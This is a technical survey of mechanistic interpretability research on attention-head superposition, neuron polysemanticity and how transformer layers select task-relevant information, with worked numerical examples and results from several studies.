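At "in", only head A attends to "keep", and "mind" scores highest. At "at", only head B does, and "bay" scores highest. At "under", both heads attend to "keep". Their effects on "mind" and "bay" cancel, so "wraps" scores highest, at +2. In this example of attention-head superposition, the two heads handle three phrases, though neither head has "wraps" as its main effect.

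Small models can learn such schemes. *Gated Attention Blocks* describes a toy model in which one result appears only when the outputs of two heads reinforce and cancel each other. The researchers then trained a modified attention layer to match the original's behaviour, with a penalty that encouraged sparsity. In this layer, each result depended on a single head.

However, a computation can involve several heads without being superposition. In another toy task, each sequence contained two tokens from 1 to 4 among irrelevant ones, and the model had to give a different answer for each of the ten possible pairs. In a model with two heads, one head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, and the other used the reverse order. If the sequence contained 3 and 4, the first head attended to the 3 and the second to the 4. Each head raised the scores of the answers consistent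 with the token it attended to, and only the correct answer got a large increase from both.

One head with at least four dimensions is enough for this task, although it looks like it requires two heads. The head can attend equally to both tokens, with each token adding 3 to the answer for the pair that contains it twice and 2 to the answer for any other pair that includes it. For 3 and 4, the correct answer gets 2 + 2 = 4 and no other answer gets more than 3. One of the researchers who built the model later agreed that a computation can involve several heads without being superposition. Anthropic's first toy model of attention superposition had a similar weakness, because its task turned out to have a straightforward solution with two heads.

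Heads can also share work when the results stay separate. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies transformers that learn to predict sequences generated by several hidden processes. The subspaces for different processes overlap before training but become nearly orthogonal during training. This separation doesn't imply that each process has its own heads.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, finds that this need not happen. The processes in this study require independent updates in orthogonal subspaces, but each update constrains only the total that the heads write. As a simplified example, suppose that an earlier token must contribute 0.5 to one result and 0.3 to another. Two heads can produce these totals in different ways:

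| Arrangement | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| One head for each result | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Both heads used for both results | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3 |

Later layers receive the same vector in both cases. In the trained models, some heads served one process alone, some served one process jointly with other heads, and some contributed to several. Which of these happened depended on the data's statistics, the number of heads and the course of training. To recover the totals across heads, the study defines "effective subspace attention", which combines the heads' attention weights with what their OV circuits write into each subspace. It can match the theoretical prediction even when the individual heads look uninterpretable.

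So a single head can produce several results and keep them separate by making them orthogonal. The study could establish this because its data came from known processes, so the correct computation was known in advance. Researchers have no such reference for a language model trained on ordinary text.

The evidence from language models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used 100,000 learned features to approximate attention in an 18-layer model. Each feature could move information through any mixture of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the approximation usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and the features became harder to interpret. They called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

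Duplicate heads could produce the same result. If several heads do nearly the same job, a feature that can use all of them will fit the layer better than one restricted to a single head, even if no behaviour is in superposition. Jermyn and colleagues found groups of induction features that relied mainly on known induction heads, so some duplication is likely.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into simpler pieces and finds that most pieces of the query and key matrices have some weight in every head. It treats this as only weak evidence that the heads compute things jointly, since a piece can have weight in a head that contributes little to what the piece does.

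In May 2026, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic still suspected that some attention behaviours are in superposition across heads, but they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They also questioned whether existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, reproduce anything that happens in real models. A convincing example would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are examined together. The heads that help Claude Haiku 3.5 decide where to break a line don't qualify, because each makes sense on its own. The team would also like to find a behaviour that exists only in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active, as with "wraps" in the example above.

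## Do single neurons change their meaning with the task?

An attention head can write different results in different directions, but an MLP neuron can only add n · w_out, a multiple of one fixed vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers add steering vectors to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. A neuron also adds a fixed vector, and the context determines how much of that vector it adds.

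Context can therefore change how strongly the neuron fires, whether n is positive or negative, and which other neurons fire with it. A neuron supplies two results at once only if w_out combines them, and their proportion is then fixed.

A neuron is slightly more flexible because n can be positive or negative. If a positive n raises the score of "he" and lowers that of "she", a negative n does the reverse. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles. Some studies count each pole separately, so a neuron that does one job when n is positive and an unrelated job when n is negative counts as two poles with one job each.

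### How two ambiguous neurons can identify one concept

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates how neurons might work together. One neuron fires for cats and chairs, and another fires for cats and bread. Neither identifies a cat by itself, but the two together do. Suppose that each neuron has an activation of 1 when its concept is present, and that a later neuron computes

cat reading = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

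| What the text is about | n₁ | n₂ | Cat reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A chair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A chair and bread | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first neuron adds the same vector for a cat as for a chair. The later neuron can respond differently to them only because the second neuron fires for one and not the other.

The last row is an error, which does little harm if chairs and bread rarely matter at the same token position. A third neuron that fires for chairs and bread could correct it, but the model would then need three neurons for three concepts, so sharing wouldn't save any. Sharing does save neurons in larger groups. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, and each pair could represent a different concept. Each neuron would then help represent 99 concepts. Two concepts with no neuron in common would together activate four neurons, which form six pairs, so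 later layers would detect four concepts that weren't there.

This is superposition in neurons. To show that a real model uses it, researchers need to find both the neurons that share a concept and the later part of the model that reads their combination.

### A meaning that changed with the dataset

The usual way to label a neuron is to collect the passages that activate it most and look for a common theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this on the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). On one dataset, individual neurons seemed to encode simple concepts. On a different dataset, the same neurons seemed to encode something else. According to a summary in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), the concepts found in different datasets were entirely unrelated.

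The model was the same each time, so the change came from the method. Suppose a neuron activates at 9 on song titles and 7 on court rulings. In a collection of legal documents, the top passages would all be court rulings. If the collection also included enough music journalism, they would all be song titles. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended using several datasets, which makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

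Labelling a neuron by its output may also help avoid the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one specific next token, and argues that these are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. Its passages came from The Pile, and each neuron's top examples included text from at least two of that dataset's collections. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

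By 2023 many researchers had stopped treating the neuron as the natural unit to study. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread that October described neurons as poor units for human understanding, and the field increasingly turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The older view is still common. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) starts from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features in a way that depends on context.

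### Do nine in ten neurons have one main job?

In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its own evidence. Nick Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to produce some of that evidence. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, led to these estimates:

| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
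|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Earlier studies found neurons much less interpretable. In a one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which means the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But these studies used different models and standards, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the tools.

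The estimate would be lower for whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and many of those could still have two jobs in total. Later layers can separate the poles because one adds the opposite of what the other adds, but an analyst who gives each neuron a single label can't separate them.

Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the exact number, which depends on how many weak activations an analyst includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated until a closer look showed that the next word was often "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

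Many of the remaining mixtures, according to Cammarata, come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to a widening set of related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but the result isn't a general operation in the strict sense, because nobody who knew only the rule "detect iy" would predict that the neuron fires for "do it yourself". Such a mixture is still less worrying than an arbitrary one, because an analyst who knows one of the neuron's meanings has some idea of where to look for the others.

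The argument also concerns a famous circuit in InceptionV1, an image model. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found that a car feature in this circuit appeared to spread over several neurons for dogs, and they took this as superposition, with later neurons recovering the car from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, so the circuit lacks the part that computed the cat reading above. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer became easy to interpret. This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for this model, but a language model could still behave differently.

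In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) also expects little superposition in MLP neurons, though not in the residual stream. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. Linsefors also notes that the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which splits weights into simpler pieces, found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons. This suggests that there were enough neurons for each piece to have its own, but it doesn't show that each piece did, since one piece can use many neurons and one neuron can belong to many pieces.

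### How many neurons does a prediction need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The MLP layers in such a model consist of many groups of neurons called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

In their first test, they kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts for each token, 320 out of 4,096 in each layer, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

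A neuron's weak firings are often the hardest to explain, so if they contribute little, an analyst can concentrate on the strong ones. However, a small average effect can include a large effect on a few tokens. If the loss were 2, a rise of 2.9% would be an average of 0.058 per token. That rise could be spread evenly, or it could all come from one token in a hundred whose loss rose by 5.8, which would divide the probability of the correct token by about 330.

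inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose about 20-fold.

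| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers make a complete explanation of a prediction look harder, but they are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a model could use 286,000 neurons for a token and each could still have a clear meaning.

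Tigges and colleagues left the "shared expert", which is active for every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the proportion of active neurons that the Goodfire test keeps rose from about 8% to 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the proportion needed to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons activated most strongly on only a few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent to that expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent specialisation came from sorting the tokens first. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

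A single behaviour can depend on far fewer neurons than a whole prediction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, using phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars have". When they replaced the activations of all but about 200 MLP neurons with averages, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. They also found small groups of neurons for individual steps of a chain of reasoning, such as getting from a city to its state before naming the state's capital.

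Earlier comparisons often made neurons look worse because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output rather than the neurons' activations. Each coordinate is a sum over thousands of neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the activations, their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

Such groups matter here because a neuron's effect depends partly on the neurons that fire beside it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for recurring groups without deciding in advance what they should do. In one case, the researchers removed all the MLP computation in six layers except for six neurons and another four that were always active, and the predicted probabilities changed very little. Many other prompts remained unexplained, either because the method missed the relevant neurons or because the computation involved many neurons.

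### Sorting a neuron's firings into modes

Two passages can look unrelated and still activate a neuron for the same reason, so Tigges and colleagues did not judge activations by topic alone. For each activation, they traced the circuit of earlier neurons that drove it and later neurons that used the output. They then grouped activations with similar circuits and called each group a mode.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had only a few modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

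One example is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for "Tornado". The connection might be spelling, since both words end in "ado", meaning, since Colorado has tornadoes, or chance. The neuron adds a vector in the same direction in both modes, so later layers must use other components' outputs to distinguish them.

Tigges and colleagues also use two case studies to examine how circuits separate mixed meanings. In the simplest arrangement, the combined effect of the other neurons outweighs that of the shared one. Suppose the Colorado neuron always adds 3 points (an invented number) to the score of "Denver".

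| Contribution to the score | "Denver" | "storm" |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado neuron, in either text | +3 | 0 |
| Other neurons, in a text about Colorado | +2 | 0 |
| Other neurons, in a text about a tornado | −1 | +5 |

In the first text "Denver" wins by 5 points to 0, and in the second "storm" wins by 5 to 2. No later neuron has to distinguish why the Colorado neuron fired. Ablating it wouldn't change the winner in the tornado text, so the second mode could be real but have little causal importance. If the model needs the neuron in both texts, a later part has to read it together with its neighbours, as in the cat example.

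The Goodfire researchers then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. A judge model that had read a description could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The researchers also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

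The last result is impressive because writing such a text requires a good idea of what makes the neuron fire. But the 95% figure is less useful than it sounds if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly identify 95 of the 100 firings, but would also predict about 5,000 firings that didn't happen.

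None of these tests is good at revealing a rare mode. A description of the Colorado neuron that left out "Tornado" would probably do almost as well on detection and simulation, and could do just as well at producing a record activation.

### Does the answer depend on the texts?

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a similar objection to Goodfire's results as a whole. One aim of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations that nobody has seen yet, so good predictions on ordinary text may not be enough. The post asks for tests on sequences with new rules that the model must learn from the prompt, random strings of words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safety training.

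This is the same problem that arose with BERT. A larger corpus makes a mistake about common text less likely, but it may contain very few examples of the unusual prompts that matter. An average over ordinary text therefore can't rule out that neurons behave differently on those prompts, though this objection isn't evidence that they do. Anyone with an open model could run the tests.

There is also evidence of mixed neurons in ordinary text. *DUNE* (2026) describes a method that splits neurons into smaller units, and illustrates it with three neurons from one layer of Gemma 3 270M:

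| Neuron | Kinds of text that activate it | Units after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 139 | Web styling, conversational prose | 24 |
| 331 | Chemistry, biology, software | 19 |
| 543 | Mathematical notation, everyday prose | 24 |

The units the researchers examined responded to narrower patterns, such as sports scores and cell biology. As with SAE features, the number of units isn't the number of jobs. We also can't tell how common such mixtures are from three neurons chosen as illustrations. This is the smallest Gemma 3 model, and it needed the largest share of its neurons for each token, so its neurons may be less specialised than those of the models Goodfire studied.

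A neuron's description can also score highly even when the neuron responds to different kinds of text. Neuron 543 responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet before splitting it scored 0.93 in DUNE's automated evaluation of descriptions, the highest of the three.

### One output, several occasions

DUNE's descriptions cover what activates a neuron, whereas *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

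The clearest example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" both when a question is about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention "John".

Whenever this neuron's gate is open, the other factor in its activation is negative, so the neuron adds a multiple of −w_out. An analyst who looked only at the words that w_out promotes would therefore get the neuron's effect backwards.

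This neuron would count as polysemantic if we classified it by its inputs, because it responds to two unrelated subjects, but as monosemantic if we classified it by its outputs, because it promotes one name. Barez and colleagues require a polysemantic neuron to affect the model's behaviour for both concepts, and this neuron would also meet that requirement if ablating it lowered the score of "John" in both texts. Goodfire's method could give either answer, depending on whether the two firings differ enough in the neurons that drive them and the neurons that use the output.

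The 1% figure measures how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time, which the "John" neuron doesn't do. The figure is therefore consistent with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. Turner and colleagues could still be right that such a neuron contributes to different computations in different contexts.

The neuron doesn't need to distinguish the two facts, because "John" is useful for both and other neurons can supply the rest. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In the question about passwords, for example, some neurons could represent software while this one supplies part of the name.

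However, a fixed output vector doesn't guarantee a fixed effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made language models perform four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered a model towards their own task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third. Since a neuron also adds a vector at varying strengths, its effect could in principle change in the same way. But Hewitt trained these vectors to behave like this, so the experiments show that later layers can respond to one direction in several ways without showing that they treat an ordinary neuron's output like this. Researchers could test this by varying a neuron's activation across its normal range while keeping the text fixed.

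It is also unclear when the "John" neuron fires. It may perform a general operation, adding "John" whenever "John" comes next. Researchers could easily test this with sentences that should continue with John Lennon or John Maynard Keynes, and with sentences about passwords or Gospels that should continue with a different name. If the neuron fires for the new Johns but not for the other names, the rule describes it well. If it fires only for the password tool and the Gospel, it has stored parts of two facts that happen to share an answer, and the label "John" would describe what the neuron adds but give very little information about when.

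## How do later layers pick the result that the task needs?

Suppose a head at the full stop in "Anna is a judge from Graz." has written both "judge" and "Graz" into the residual stream. If the next sentence begins "Her home town is", the model has to use "Graz" rather than "judge". It could do this in at least five ways, alone or in combination.

| Mechanism | How it would pick "Graz" |
|---|---|
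| A reader tuned to one direction | A later component reads only the direction for places |
| A changed query | The words "home town" change a later head's query, so it attends to a position that holds "Graz" |
| A gate in an MLP | The neurons that pass on "judge" stay at zero unless the text asks about a job |
| Cancellation | Another component lowers the score of "judge" |
| An early task signal | Information about the question enters the stream early and changes what many later components respond to |

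A tuned reader can't select the result that the task needs on its own, because it passes on "Graz" whatever the question is. Something else has to determine whether that output affects the answer. Cancellation can also go wrong. For example, Wang found attention heads that lower the score of the right answer.

### Why a linear reading can't switch

Let u and v be the strengths of two results in the stream, and let c be a task signal that is 1 when the task needs u and 0 when it needs v. A linear reader computes a weighted sum:

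reading = a·u + b·v + d·c + e

No fixed weights let the reader output u whenever c is 1 and v whenever c is 0. The first requires a = 1 and b = 0, while the second requires a = 0 and b = 1. Changing c only adds or removes the constant d, whatever u and v are.

Two ReLU neurons are enough to solve the problem:

output = ReLU(u − M(1 − c)) + ReLU(v − Mc)

Here M is a number larger than either result is likely to be. With u = 6, v = 4 and M = 10, the neurons give:

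| Task signal | Neuron for u | Neuron for v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | ReLU(6 − 0) = 6 | ReLU(4 − 10) = 0 | 6 |
| c = 0 | ReLU(6 − 10) = 0 | ReLU(4 − 0) = 4 | 4 |

The task signal pushes the unwanted result below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. This works for any u and v between 0 and 10. If u were 13, the neuron for u would still give 3 when c is 0, and the output would be 7 instead of 4. With a half-strength signal (c = 0.5), the output is 1, which is neither of the two results nor their average.

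The gated neurons in Llama and similar models can select more directly, because they multiply two values computed from their input. If the gate depends on the task signal and the other value is u, the neuron passes on u when the signal is strong and almost nothing when it is absent. Unlike the ReLU version, this also works when u is negative.

A model can sometimes pick the right result without a gate. If "judge" scores 6 and "Graz" scores 4, a task signal that adds 5 points to every town makes "Graz" win, and the same signal would work for a baker from Lyon. But the two tasks must have different sets of possible answers. Addition and subtraction share the same ten digits. For a 3 above a 7, addition gives 0 and subtraction gives 6, so switching to subtraction must raise the score of 6 relative to 0. For a 3 above a 3, addition gives 6 and subtraction gives 0, so the same switch must do the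 reverse, and no fixed change to the scores can do both.

### Changing where a later head attends

A later head can also select a result by attending to different positions in different tasks, if its query carries information about the task. This separates results only if they are at different positions. A head that attends to the full stop copies whatever its OV circuit reads there, which could include both "judge" and "Graz". The model could instead use two later heads, one that reads jobs and one that reads places, each attending to the full stop only when its own result is needed.

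In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested what information such a query carries. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of items and asked it to find, for example, the fruit. At the last token, a small set of heads in the middle layers attended to the fruit. The researchers copied these heads' queries into a prompt that listed different items and asked for a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model then preferred the fruit in the new list.

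The heads were found using categories of objects, but the method worked nearly as well for professions, at 84%. It worked in about half of cases for nationalities and in only 4% for rhyming words. The heads therefore seem to perform one general operation, attending to the items whose meaning fits the question, and the query determines which items fit.

When the question came before the list, replacing the queries had little effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that, with this order, the model relies more on checking each item as it reads it and storing the result with that item. The same task can therefore involve selection at the end of the prompt or much earlier, depending on whether the question comes first.

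### Narrow channels between heads

A head's query depends on what earlier components wrote, so one head can steer another. In the name task, inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to the repeated name. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the signal that passes between them in GPT-2 Small. They measured how well the directions that one matrix writes match those that another reads:

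composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix, W₂ is the later head's QK matrix, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. When the researchers scored whole matrices, pairs of heads known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They then used singular value decomposition to split the inhibition heads' matrices into parts that each write along one direction. One or two parts of each head had unusually high scores. In head 8.6, the highest-scoring part was five standard deviations above that head's average. Removing the highest-scoring part of a single inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%.

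Each part writes along one line, so its signal is a single number. Merullo and colleagues set this number by hand for one of the heads. Moving it from one end of the line to the other switched the mover head from avoiding the first name in the sentence to avoiding the second, whatever the names were. The signal therefore encodes a position rather than a name, which helps explain why the same heads could also steer attention among colours.

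The channel is only part of the mechanism. Patching it between prompts removed 97.5% of the correct name's lead over the other name, but reversed the answer only 35% of the time.

A narrow channel may also limit how many items a model can handle. In another test, each prompt listed several objects and then repeated all but one of them in a different order. GPT-2 Small had to name the missing object, and with three objects it was right 64% of the time. When the researchers set the channels of three inhibition heads together, choosing values based on the correct object's position, accuracy rose to 86%. With eight objects, it rose to about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four.

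This three-dimensional space contained a separate region for each position in the list. As the list grew, the regions shrank, and at around nine or ten objects they began to break up, which fits the model's poor performance on long lists. The researchers had to know the answer to choose the settings, so the experiment shows that later heads can use these signals, and that the model often fails to produce the right one.

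### Two questions about the same facts

In October 2026, Mohapatra and Bassett reported experiments that follow the same heads while only the task changes. Each prompt states whether three links are present, from A to B, from B to C and from A to C, with made-up names in place of the letters. One instruction asks whether both links on the path from A through B to C are present, and the other asks whether the direct link from A to C is present. If the path is complete but the direct link is missing, the answer is "true" for the first instruction and "false" for the second, although the prompts state the same facts.

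The study covers five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Falcon-H1 models. In each model, the researchers chose three heads, labelled H1, H2 and H3 in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream. They then measured two things:

influence of i on j = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 4

importance of i = answer margin with i intact − answer margin with i replaced by its average

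To measure influence, they pushed the output of head i two standard deviations in each direction along the line that separates the two instructions. The values zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the resulting activations at a later site j, also in standard deviations, and the 4 is the distance in standard deviations between the two pushed outputs. The answer margin is the correct answer's score minus the other answer's score. Unlike importance, which measures a head's effect on the answer, influence measures its effect on later parts of the model.

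Influence changed with the instruction in all five models. In the smaller Falcon model, H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.011 for the path question to 0.024 for the direct link, while its influence on the later point in the stream fell from 0.045 to 0.035. These effects are small, since changing H1 by one standard deviation moved H3 by only about a fortieth of a standard deviation.

Mohapatra and Bassett compared the two measures in four of the models and found that the pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance. This comparison is less informative than it sounds because the later point in the stream makes up at least 97.8% of the squared size of the importance pattern, which leaves little room for that pattern to change. When they compared only the heads, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was clear.

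### Switching the task from inside

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed the task without changing the prompt. Each prompt now asked either whether fact 1 was present or whether fact 2 was present. The researchers measured the difference between the activations for the two questions just before layer 12, from the number in the question to the end of the prompt. They averaged this difference over only those prompts in which both questions had the same answer, so that it would capture the question and not the answer. They then added the average difference to the activations for prompts that asked about fact 1, and subtracted it from the activations for prompts that asked about fact 2.

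In both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, this edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions had opposite answers, and on none of the 512 where they had the same answer. Random edits of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers. In Gemma, the answer to the written question led the other answer by an average of 8.99 points before the edit and trailed it by 8.97 afterwards.

The researchers used the same edit whatever the facts were. It turned "true" into "false" when only fact 1 was present, and "false" into "true" when only fact 2 was. As with the shared digits in arithmetic, no fixed change to the final scores could do both, so the edit must have changed how later layers processed the facts.

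Mohapatra and Bassett changed one fact at a time and measured the squared change in each head's output. The table shows the results for prompts that asked about fact 1, before and after the edit.

| Head | Response to fact 1 | Response to fact 2 | Increase in fact 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 | 78.9 points |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 | 97.1 points |
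| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 | 68.7 points |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 | 91.8 points |

The shares also include a third fact that neither question was about. A head with parallel outputs would respond to facts 1 and 2 under both questions, and a later part would have to select between them. H2 and H3 respond mainly to the fact the task needs, so much of the selection has already happened by the time they write their outputs. H2 still carries a noticeable trace of the other fact, while H3, six to eight layers later, carries very little.

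Most other heads behaved similarly. The researchers scored all 672 heads in Gemma and all 1,600 in Qwen from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a head's response moved entirely to the other fact. In the last third of the layers after the edit, the median score was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

It is still unclear how H2 responds to a different fact after the edit. The edit may change H2's query, so that it attends to a different statement. Or H2 may attend to the same place as before, where earlier components have now written a different fact. Comparing H2's attention weights before and after the edit would be a simple first test. If the weights barely change, the selection probably happens before H2, but if they move from one fact to the other, part of the selection happens inside H2.

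### Does the same output have a different effect?

Selection can continue after a shared head has written its output. To test this, Mohapatra and Bassett pushed H2's output in two directions and recorded how H3 changed. For each prompt, they used these results to build two linear maps, one before the edit and one after it, that predict a change in H3 from a change in H2. They then replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt in which one fact was different, and used the maps to predict how H3 would change.

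| Squared error in predicting H3 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting no change | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the current task | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

Using the current task's map instead of the average map reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. In Gemma, the current task's map removed about 82% of the error from predicting no change, so it describes the connection well. In Qwen, it removed only about 19%. The evidence that H3 responds differently to H2 in each task is therefore good for Gemma and weak for Qwen. The maps also require new measurements for every prompt, so they can't yet predict what will happen on an unfamiliar one.

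The researchers also tested versions of the two models that they had fine-tuned on questions about links. The models had to say whether two links were both present. The researchers changed H2's output by the same amount each time, as if a missing link had become present, which would change the correct answer only if the other link was already present. In Gemma, H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large when the other link was present as when it was absent. In Qwen, it was 1.53 times as large. Since the change in H2 was identical, the difference must have arisen after H2. But H3 still responded when the change didn't affect the correct answer, and in Gemma only one of the two links showed the expected effect after the researchers adjusted for random changes.

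Finally, they left the early edit in place and restored one head at a time to its output from the unedited run. If H2 or H3 were responsible for the switch, restoring it should have brought back much of the original answer's lead. The effect was tiny:

| Head restored | Share of the edit's effect reversed, Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | 1.13% | 0.62% |
| H3 | 1.61% | 1.37% |

These heads switch almost completely from one fact to the other, yet the model's answer hardly depends on either head alone, probably because many other heads switch at the same time. Restoring increasingly large groups of heads would show how many the answer depends on.

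Much of the selected information passes through the tokens after the question. In the experiment with paths and direct links, the researchers altered the activations for one fact, which affected the answer more when the fact was relevant. For the link from A to B, this extra effect was 13.1 points in Gemma and 36.5 in Qwen. They then restored the whole residual stream at a later layer, but only at the tokens after the question. This removed 6.9 points of the extra effect in Gemma and 35.2 in Qwen, after adjustment for random changes. In Qwen, nearly all of the selected information was therefore at those tokens by layer 32, although no single head seems to be responsible for it.

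### Vectors that specify a task

The edit at layer 12 changed the activations at every token from the number in the question onwards, so its success doesn't show that the task signal is compact. Other researchers have looked for a single vector that can determine which task a model performs.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues gave models prompts with worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They identified the heads whose outputs did most to restore the right answer when the examples were scrambled. For each task, they averaged each of these heads' outputs and summed the averages to get a "function vector". They then added this vector to the stream at the last token of a prompt with a new word and no examples.

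| Model | Heads used | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 10 | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 100 | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These averages cover six tasks, including opposites, capitals and French translations. They include only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can restore.

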